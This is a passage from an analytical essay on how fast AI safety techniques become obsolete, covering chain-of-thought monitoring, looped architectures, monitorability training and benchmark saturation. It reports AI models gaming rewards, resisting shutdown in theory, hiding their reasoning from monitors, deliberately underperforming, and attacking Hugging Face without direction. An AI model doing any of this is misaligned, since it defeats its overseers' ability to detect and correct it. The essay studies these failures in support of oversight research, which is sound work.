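but each qᵢ can now be a score from a smaller language model or any other check, so nobody needs to solve a whole planning problem. The system increases the weight of the penalty after a harmful outcome and reduces it after a harmless one. On a modified set of programming tasks, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately trying to cause harm, and the rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target.

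Leike and colleagues had included both problems in their gridworlds, a set of tests on grids of at most ten by ten squares. In one test, the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted at a square on its route to the goal, but it can detour to a button that disables the off switch. Some tests give the agent a visible reward and keep a hidden score that measures what the designers really want. Two advanced agents of the time learned to earn the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score.

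*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the boards into text and gave them to four language models. In one test, taking a shortcut reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut whether or not it was supervised, and averaged 28.1 on the visible reward but 13.4 on the hidden score. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between the two scores. The old tests could therefore still reveal a fault, but they could also give misleading results. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got nearly full marks for accepting interruption because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect.

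### Debate, amplification and agent foundations

By 2018 researchers also asked how people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) with pictures of handwritten digits, using a small network that could see only six pixels as the judge. When the debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59% to 89%. In amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI assistants, then trains a new assistant to imitate the combined result. Christiano and others tested this on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph.

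Both proposals fit today's training awkwardly because, according to Dung and Mai, they assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas language models now acquire most of their abilities first, by predicting text. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's oversight team still spends most of its effort on debate experiments, which it has not yet published. The team has also worked on a flaw in the original scheme, in which a dishonest debater can split an easy question into so many hard ones that the opponent cannot find the false step. In the revised version, the opponent gives a probability for each claim and the dishonest debater has to say which probability is wrong. Eight years after the first paper, no one has announced using debate in a product.

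Much of the work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal agents, took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Burden and colleagues describe a well-known 2015 result by Soares and others about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent will resist shutdown if it values being shut down too little, and will provoke people into pressing the button if it values it too much. If its designers balance the values so that it is indifferent, it will take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

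This result concerns agents that maximise an explicit utility function, which developers do not write into language models. Its influence is easier to find in later researchers' ideas and work. Biyani and colleagues cite the 2015 paper as part of the theory that led them to expect resistance to shutdown. A coauthor, Elliott Thornley, has also designed a type of agent meant not to resist shutdown. Nobody uses that design today, but Dung and Mai suggest keeping it in reserve in case resistance becomes a serious problem.

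It may be unfair to judge agent foundations by its applications. *What just happened?* recalls that Soares described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work in terms of what people still couldn't solve if the challenge were much simpler, and that Yudkowsky discouraged attempts to link the work directly to applications. Its author now hopes that agent foundations can help align neural networks. Theorists have also relaxed some of the old assumptions. Shah and Farquhar describe a proof by their colleagues that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of the world, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's behaviour without assuming that the agent is highly rational.

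### Interpretability from image networks to language models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others studied a network that classifies images and found neurons that detected recognisable features, such as curves. In one circuit, neurons that detected windows, car bodies and wheels fed into another that detected cars. Other neurons responded to unrelated things, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

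In language models, neurons that mix several concepts came to look normal, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Ideally each feature stands for a single concept, even if every neuron is a mixture. Sparse autoencoders were the focus of Google DeepMind's interpretability research in August 2024. The team then tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and in 2025 moved most of its effort elsewhere. Shah and Farquhar report that the team still releases sparse autoencoders for outside research on Google's open Gemma models, along with related tools called transcoders. Researchers have continued the search for circuits in language models, using transcoders to trace them.

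Researchers turned away from sparse autoencoders because they changed their minds about how to interpret language models, even though the leading models were transformers throughout. They may change their minds again. If neurons in language models prove easier to interpret than researchers assumed, the 2020 practice of studying neurons one at a time could regain some of its value. Estimates of how long a technique will last therefore have to allow for changes in understanding as well as changes in engineering.

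### What reached production at Google DeepMind

The July 2026 summary by Shah and Farquhar distinguishes research from work that reached production. Google's defences against misuse of its Gemini models now include probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag signs of a problem. The team has also helped build monitors into the AI agents that Google uses internally. These and the team's work on chain-of-thought monitoring are the summary's clearest examples of safety techniques in daily use.

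Probing and preference learning have similar histories, though neither comes directly from the eight lines of work. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described probes in 2016 using image networks. A probe assumes only that a simple classifier can read the relevant information from a network's internal activity, so no one has to understand the neurons or circuits involved. Like preference learning, probing survived the move from one kind of network to another because it assumed little about either.

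The summary includes a study by the team titled *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If the title is accurate, much of Gemini's safe behaviour comes from this stage rather than from preference learning, which descends from the 2017 paper.

Google DeepMind has also changed its mind about working far ahead. The team used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and it avoided working on Gemini's immediate needs partly because they seemed to be poor analogies for future risks. It is now betting on a short lead time, because it expects today's models to be similar enough to the AI systems that will speed up AI research that progress will transfer between them. But the team credits its safety framework with getting it to develop defences well before Google needed them, and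 says the early start was particularly useful for probes, which required changes to many parts of Google's systems.

### A rough half-life

The surviving share of a piece of work is the fraction of its original value that remains when people need it. Nobody has measured this for safety techniques, so the table below uses a rough score. A technique scores 1 if leading developers use it in their products, ½ if researchers are still building on the method itself, and 0 if little more than the problem or the vocabulary remains. The scores, unlike the dates, are judgements.

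| Technique and first paper | Built for | Original result | State in 2025–2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | Simulated robots and Atari games | Agents learned from hundreds or thousands of comparisons | A standard stage in training language models | 1 |
| Assistance games (2016) | Small grids | The best joint plan reduces to a one-agent problem | Research, including a Minecraft assistant | ½ |
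| Safe interruptibility (2016) | Agents learning in finite worlds | Q-learning does not learn to avoid interruption | Researchers test for the problem with other tools | 0 |
| Side-effect penalties (2018) | Small simulated worlds | Agents can lose reward for irreversible changes | Research on language-model agents | ½ |
| AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) | Game-playing agents | Good agents failed on hidden safety scores | Research with text versions | ½ |
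| Debate and amplification (2018) | Digit images and algorithmic problems | Debaters helped a weak judge | Active research, mostly unpublished at Google DeepMind | ½ |
| Agent foundations (2015) | Ideal utility maximisers | Simple ways of valuing shutdown create bad incentives | Concepts and background theory | 0 |
| Interpretability of image networks (2020) | Image classifiers | Neurons form understandable circuits | Research on circuits and features in language models | ½ |

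The scores add up to 3.5 out of 8, a surviving share of 44%. The first papers are about nine years old on average. If value shrinks at a constant rate δ, the depreciation rate, the share left after t years is e^(−δt), so

δ = ln(1/0.44) / 9 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9% a year. The half-life, the time in which half the value disappears, is ln 2 / δ, or about seven and a half years. Other standards of survival give very different answers.

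| What counts as surviving | Share | Depreciation rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in leading products | 1 of 8, or 12.5% | 23% a year | 3 years |
| Full credit for products, half for research | 3.5 of 8, or 44% | 9% a year | 7.5 years |
| Either products or continuing research | 6 of 8, or 75% | 3% a year | 22 years |

The rates in these rows partly measure different things. The 23% rate includes ordinary research failure, since some techniques, such as assistance games, were never widely used. The 3% rate is closer to strict obsolescence. The two techniques that score zero both modelled AI agents in ways that don't suit language models, either as learners in a finite world or as maximisers of an explicit utility function. The 23% rate is more relevant to whether a new technique will ever protect anyone, and the 3% rate to whether a change of paradigm will make a working technique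 obsolete.

Eight cases are too few to estimate the half-life precisely. Even if they were a random sample, one success in eight would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%, and so with a half-life of one to ten years. If Google DeepMind's unpublished work on debate reached a product tomorrow, the strictest estimate of the half-life would rise from three years to four and a half.

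These cases are also not a random sample, because people choose them with hindsight. Everyone lists preference learning because it succeeded. Leike and colleagues mention several proposals from the same period that few people now discuss, such as letting an interrupted agent finish its task in a simulation. Including more of these would probably lower the share of successes. Adding probes would raise it to two in nine by the strictest standard, with a half-life of about four years.

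Weighting all eight lines of work equally is another problem. If preference learning accounted for half of the set's original value, the surviving share would be at least 50% and the half-life at least nine years, even if the rest were now worthless. An early funder who backed all eight would care more about the surviving share than about how many lines failed. But a funder in 2016 could not have known which line deserved the extra weight.

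The scores also leave out influence through people and ideas, which was large and may not all have been good. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. *What just happened?* disagrees, citing raters who preferred a small InstructGPT model to a much larger model. It argues that alignment researchers helped create the product that drew many billions of dollars into AI. If that is right, the most successful technique in the set also reduced the time left to prepare the others.

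## Chain-of-thought monitoring and changes in model architecture

The older record suggests that safety techniques have a half-life of roughly seven and a half years. At that rate, a technique published in July 2025 would keep half its value until early 2033. Chain-of-thought monitoring has weakened much faster. In this technique, a second AI model reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and flags signs of bad intent so that people or software can step in. About 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended it in July 2025 and warned that it might not last. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that its newest model was substantially harder to monitor.

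### Why hard reasoning has to appear in words

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the fact that transformers have to write tokens to carry out long sequential calculations. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which does a step of calculation and passes the result up to the next. At the top, the model produces a token. Results from a high layer can reach a lower one only through the tokens already written, which are fed back in at the bottom. A model with 100 layers can therefore take at most 100 steps in a row before it has to produce a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can take up to 100,000 steps.

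*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concluded that transformers must use written reasoning as working memory when a task is hard enough. Models learn from human text, so people can usually follow the models' reasoning. Many of the worst harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would probably take long planning, some of which should be visible in the written reasoning.

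Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. This habit helps a monitor, but it is less dependable than a need to write the reasoning out, because training can remove it. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's reasoning could catch cheating on programming tasks far better than watching its actions alone. Korbak's team could not tell how much of this kind of success came from need and how much from habit.

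The July 2025 paper called monitorability, the extent to which written reasoning reveals what drove an answer, a "fragile opportunity". It named several things that could end it:

- Heavier reinforcement learning. If training rewards only correct results, the model has less reason to keep its reasoning readable.
- Training on the reasoning itself. Rewarding short or inoffensive reasoning may make it a less faithful guide to the model's decisions.
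- Indirect pressure. Training on final answers can change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both.
- New architectures. Some designs let a model reason at length in internal numbers without writing anything.
- Greater ability. Models may learn to do more silently, or to disguise their reasoning when someone is watching.

Korbak and colleagues advised developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before releasing a model. A developer that released a model with a new architecture and no monitorable reasoning should explain the decision in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

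### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Some of the card's figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (the previous model) | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
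|---|---|---|---|
| Length of competition mathematics problem solved half the time with no written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters | 16.1% | 60.9% | OpenAI |
| Deliberately wrong answers caught by a monitor that saw only the reasoning, when testers had told the model to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% | OpenAI |

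These figures are all measurements, but the Institute warned that the first may be too high for Astra because the model might have been trained on some of the problems. The second figure matters because a model that can change its reasoning on request may also be able to change it to mislead a monitor.

Most of the decline in ordinary conditions came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. On several tests, its longer chains of thought were about as revealing as Sol's. They were less revealing on a few others, including one about health questions, where outside opinions shifted Astra's answers but Astra presented those answers in its reasoning as independent conclusions. In another test, Astra wrote less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

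Results were more reassuring for tasks that require long reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while doing programming work, choosing problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time. So Astra still has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough. But fewer tasks are now that hard, and it writes out its reasoning less often on the others.

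*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, objects that this leaves more room for misconduct than OpenAI suggests. It compares the model to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still write down train times, as long as the plot stays out of the notebook. A model might likewise use its written reasoning for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task.

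Developers can also monitor what a model does. In sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. Actions are much less informative when a model underperforms on purpose, because a deliberate failure looks like a genuine one. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance if Astra tried to hide it. That would make other safety tests less trustworthy, because a model could appear less dangerous than it is. Most of these results came from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave. Overall, the company found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

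### Greater capability or a different architecture

Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes, none of which is a change in architecture: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything.

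Shortly before the release, however, The Information had reported that Astra used a looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth. A looped transformer sends its calculations through the same block of layers several times before writing the next token. The number of layers a calculation passes through is then

depth = fixed layers + loops × repeated layers.

For example, a model with 10 fixed layers and 20 repeated ones has a depth of 30 layers with one loop, 90 with four and 650 with 32. Each extra loop lets the model take more steps in a row without writing them down. Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, had cited an early study of this design as an example of the architectural threat.

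OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited looping to keep Astra's reasoning readable (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*). *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Pachocki's statement on X that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. From this, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. OpenAI has not published the design, so both its details and the idea that looping caused the decline remain speculation.

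OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its own reasoning. That statement does not cover the jump in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, which looping should affect most. Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, went further and attributed the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that capability is probably not the whole explanation. It estimates that general progress would have brought Astra to between five and nine minutes on the silent mathematics test. The measured 30.9 minutes is 3.4 to 6.2 times that range. The estimate is a rough reading of a trend, and leaked test problems could account for part of the gap. The commentary adds that it would be worse news if OpenAI were right that capability explains the result, because a developer can stop using an architecture but will not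 want to give up capability.

Monitorability can also fall without a change in architecture. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit, sometimes writing three times as much, while still reasoning about how to stay within it. Across all the tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the runs in which a model cheated. Developers cannot write perfect rewards for complex work, so heavier reinforcement learning may reduce monitorability even if nobody intends it.

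### An experiment with looped models

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested the effect of looping directly in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (October 2026). They used two small models from ByteDance's Ouro family, which can run with different numbers of loops on the same weights. This let the researchers change the depth without changing what the model had learned. They compared the default of four loops with six and eight. In the larger model, which has 48 layers, going from four loops to eight raised the depth from 192 layers to 384.

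The researchers chose eight tasks and added a clue to each question, such as the correct answer offered as a user's guess. A second model then judged whether the written reasoning showed that the clue had influenced the answer. To score the result, they first calculated the smallest share of correct answers that must have depended on the clue:

share due to clue = (success with clue − success without) / success with clue.

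The monitorability score is the share of correct answers in which the monitor detected the clue's influence, divided by the minimum share that depended on the clue and capped at 100%. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time with the clue and 40% without it. At least half of its correct answers with the clue then depended on it. If the monitor detects the influence in 30% of those correct answers, the score is 30% divided by 50%, or 60%.

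Under stress tests, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's scores fell on three tasks as the number of loops increased from four to eight. They dropped from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. In one logic problem, the reasoning referred to the clue 22 times with four loops, six times with six and not at all with eight.

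Neither weaker performance nor shorter reasoning seems to explain the fall in monitorability. Across 32 combinations of task, model and stress test, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or reasoning length. But eight loops is twice the default number, and the logic task, which had the largest fall, contained only 50 questions.

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth and found no systematic gap. Without stress tests, the looped model averaged 81%, while the ordinary ones averaged between 67% and 77%. The models differed in training data and abilities, which could hide an effect of looping. Nanbeige also runs its 22 layers only twice, which Raschka describes as roughly doubling the size of the model without adding weights. Two loops may therefore do little more than adding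 ordinary layers would.

The experiment makes it plausible that deep looping harms monitorability on some tasks, but it cannot establish what happened to Astra, a far more capable model with an unpublished design. It also suggests that the number of loops matters more than whether a model loops at all. A ban on looping would therefore be cruder than a limit on depth, and would do nothing about ordinary models that become deeper.

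### Training models to stay monitorable

Two methods published in October 2026 offer some hope of repair. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that helps to predict its answer. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, each followed by an answer. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, the reward for an answer is

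r = ln(p / p̄),

where p is the probability of that answer after its own chain of thought and p̄ is the average of its probabilities after each of the chains. Suppose there are two chains, and an answer has a 90% probability after its own and 10% after the other. The average is 50%, so the reward is ln 1.8, or about 0.59. If the answer is equally likely after either chain, the reasoning reveals nothing about it and the reward is zero. A second part of the method discourages the model from changing what its reasoning means, which makes it harder to develop a private code. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model does not learn to fool a particular one.

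The researchers tested this method on models whose reasoning had become less informative because of other training. In a programming test, a monitor caught 37.4% of cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. In a customer-service test, it caught 93.1% of deceptive replies, up from 39.5%. The method worked less well on a model trained to reason briefly, recovering 56% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions but only 24% on competition mathematics.

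Yan and Hewitt instead had a language model work out what a flawed reward actually favoured, then included its description in the training prompts. The trained models became more likely to mention the reward's flaw in their reasoning, and average monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

Both methods repair damage done by training. None of the models in these experiments was looped, and neither method has been shown to preserve monitorability in a model that can reason without writing much down. Anwar and colleagues say that further work must establish whether their gains survive continued training and deliberate evasion, particularly as models get better at silent reasoning.

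### What the early warning was worth

OpenAI had time to prepare for this decline. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users, partly so that the reasoning would not be under pressure to look acceptable. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of how much a model's reasoning reveals. The company ran these tests on Astra and could report the decline on the day of release. Without them, the first sign of the decline might have been an incident that a monitor missed.

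The technique had also already been useful. In July 2026, a year after the paper by Korbak and colleagues, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. According to Kahn, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

But despite the warning, no replacement was ready in time. Korbak wrote in September 2026 that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute. At Astra's launch, Pachocki was still listing possible remedies, including monitors that read a model's internal activity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). No one had known when the decline would come, either. The 2025 paper named many threats but gave no dates, and *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* found no one who had predicted a fall this large.

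Disclosure could give researchers better notice of architectural changes. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with technical specifications. Dean Ball, a policy writer, wants independent experts to examine developers' architectural decisions and report to the government and the public. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is a small example of what developers could disclose, but he made it on social media after a leak. OpenAI has also promised to limit further loss of monitoring unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it has not said what the limit is.

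The most useful disclosure would include a model's depth per token and the length of task it can complete without written reasoning. Developers choose depth in advance, so it can provide warning before training is finished. They have reasons to increase it, since looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to studies that Kahn cites. Researchers have already trained one with up to 32 loops. If OpenAI is right about Astra, however, depth alone would have provided little warning. Task length would show a decline from either cause, but it can't be measured until there is a model to test.

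The value of starting early on a technique with a known weak point depends heavily on the lead time. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak point has a 30% chance each year of making the technique useless. The technique then has a 70% chance of surviving for one year, 34% for three and about 1% for twelve, the lead time implied by Ord's median forecast. Improving today's chain-of-thought monitors is therefore a good use of effort if dangerous systems are a year away, but a poor one if they are twelve years away and the improvement has no use before then. For longer lead times, research into monitors that do not need written reasoning is a better use of effort, and the best time to begin it is when the weak point becomes known.

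## How alignment datasets and safety tests age

Datasets depend less on a model's architecture than chain-of-thought monitors do, but they can still lose much of their value within months. Training data ages when new models stop producing the kind of answers it contains, or when later training contradicts it. A test ages when it becomes too easy for models, when its questions leak into their training data, or when models can recognize it as a test.

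### Preference data from older models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from people's comparisons of one language model's answers. Training then changes that language model, or the developer replaces it, and the new answers differ from the ones people compared. The reward model makes more mistakes on these unfamiliar answers, and training favours the ones it scores too highly. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this process can miss the best result even with unlimited data on the earlier model's answers.

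The mismatch between a dataset's stored answers and a model's own is easy to detect. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from a public preference dataset and compared the stored answers with fresh ones from several models. The models gave their own answers a higher probability than the stored ones in 84% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Meta measured how much such changes hurt performance over time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that the company repeatedly retrained on people's judgements of which replies were more engaging. The table shows how often successive reward models correctly predicted people's choices in each batch of data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

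| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's advantage over guessing fell by about two-thirds in less than four weeks, from 22.5 points to 7.2. It then stayed roughly level until December, so the decline was not constant. Part of the drop may not be due to age, because each batch seems to capture somewhat different preferences. When annotators chatted with the model themselves instead of judging finished conversations, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing.

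The old data still had some use. The December model, trained on all four batches, predicted September's choices slightly better than the September model did. Nie and colleagues attribute the batches' compatibility to the consistent instructions they gave annotators. Their figures measure engagement, and people's views on which replies are dangerous may change more slowly than their taste in conversation.

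For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons, regularly switching to the latest version of its chatbot. Two reward models from outside Meta predicted only 43.8% and 53.4% of the choices in its safety data, while Meta's own safety model predicted 64.5%. The outside models also differed in design, so training data may not explain the whole gap. Meta still kept older public datasets in its training mix, including Anthropic's comparisons of harmful answers, because it saw no sign that they did damage.

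Experiments that change only the source of the answers give mixed results. *CroCo* (2026) trained the model EuroLLM-9B on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the model's own answers gave better results in 10 of 14 settings. With answers from a smaller model and everything else unchanged, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often disappeared. *AIR* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for an 8-billion-parameter model, which did 1.2 points better with other models' answers than with its own. It did best when each pair contained one of its own answers and one from another model.

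The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that a model's own answers help mainly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference to open-ended writing. None of these three experiments compares a model with its successor, so they show how much harm a mismatch does but not how quickly the mismatch grows.

### Documents that teach values

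Documents describing how an AI should behave do not depend on any particular model's answers, so they might stay useful longer than preference data. Developers can add them to pretraining or to midtraining, which continues pretraining on selected text before the model learns to be an assistant.

In January 2026, adding stories of well-behaved AI to training data looked promising. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was invented articles, papers and stories in which AI systems behaved well when the stakes were high. The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the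 time. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

Much of the benefit survived later training. After both models were trained as assistants and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit. A team could therefore write such documents early and store them, and a developer could add them without repeating a full training run. The full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips.

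A stress test in September 2026 showed how easily later data can override such documents. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a charter that assigns work by fixed rules and ignores cost. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show whether the choice was meant to follow the charter or minimize cost. In new cases where the charter and cost favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

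The researchers then repeated the last stage after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of conflicting examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. Two Gemma 3 models were similarly sensitive. The effect also worked in reverse, reducing how often a model taught to seek profit did so from 92% to 46%.

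Other changes to later training also weakened the documents' effect:

- Missing examples. When the final stage demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. For the larger Gemma 3 model, the figures were 37% and 26%.
- A different training method. In a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning first, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the last stage used imitation, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning.

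These results do not contradict those of Tice and colleagues, because their later training did not deliberately oppose the documents. But the GLM model that had largely stopped following the charter still recited and endorsed it in conversation, so a test in which a model chooses between two described actions, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, might similarly miss a change in what the model does while working.

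Baines and colleagues used an artificial task, mostly ran each condition once, and relied on public methods that may be worse than those of leading companies. They also cite conflicting evidence from those companies. Anthropic researchers found that the effects of midtraining can persist through reinforcement learning, while OpenAI researchers found that these effects tend to disappear when models learn to reason. Training on later data can also undo ordinary safety training. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, found that after an aligned model was trained on insecure code, the probabilities it assigned to harmful text were similar to those of the original, unaligned model.

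If someone writes such documents in 2026 for a model of 2036, other people will choose the training data that comes after the documents. A few conflicting examples, perhaps included by accident, could cancel their effect. Even if the documents are still readable, someone will have to test them again with each new training recipe.

### Tests that become too easy or leak

A test can compare models only if some of them fail questions that others pass. As models improve, the test becomes saturated, meaning that their scores bunch so closely near the top that the differences are no larger than chance would produce.

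Some recent tests have lasted only months. The figures for FrontierMath come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, published that test's starting score and verified the later scores that Mowshowitz quotes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports OpenAI's decision about that test.

| Test | Subject | Early result | Later result |
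|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | About 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026, on a revised version |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Reasoning in unfamiliar environments | Under 1% in March 2026 | In November 2026, 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | Introduced in 2024 | Set aside by OpenAI in February 2026 |

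FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in 14 months. ARC-AGI-3 made the same change in eight months on the adapted set-up, but scores on the standard set-up could still improve.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because of leaks. Once a test is public, its questions and answers spread across the web and may end up in training data. A model can then score well by remembering solutions instead of working them out. OpenAI also found that many of the test's automatic checks rejected correct solutions, so scores were misleading even for models that hadn't seen the answers.

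These three tests measure capability. The best comparable figures for safety tests come from *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the results of 81 models in HELM Safety, a collection of safety datasets. By June 2026, the average pass rate was 92% to 94% on three of the four datasets that test whether models refuse harmful requests. Those three were published in 2022 and 2023, so models took at most about four years to reach that level. The average was 67% on the fourth, HarmBench, which was published in 2024. That score is hard to interpret because it combines direct requests, requests hidden in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text, and models that do well on one kind may do badly on another.

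If nearly every model refuses plain requests for dangerous instructions, developers have largely solved that problem. But a test made up of such requests is then saturated, and no longer helps find the problems that remain. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), most leading models rarely broke the rules when asked directly, but some did much worse when testers disguised their requests.

The broadest study of saturation, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues' *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), covers 60 text-based tests, mostly of capability. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

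R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference,

saturation = e^(−R²).

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the two models score 92% and 90%. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, here 100. The standard error is then about 4 points, R is about 0.5 and the saturation score is 0.78, which counts as high because it is at least 0.7.

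By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests were highly saturated. But that number depends heavily on the square root. If the formula used all 10,000 questions in the example, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the saturation score almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made that change across their data, the ranking of the tests stayed similar, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same band out of five.

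Of the tests less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If tests saturated at a constant rate, and 42.9% did so within two years, at least 75% would be highly saturated after five. Some tests therefore seem to saturate quickly while others last. The sample may also understate saturation among older tests, because it included only tests with up-to-date results, and people tend to stop reporting results on tests that have become useless.

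### Tests that models recognise

A model may recognise a safety test from a familiar question format or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. It may then behave better than usual, or worse if it infers that its actions have no real consequences. Either way, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use.

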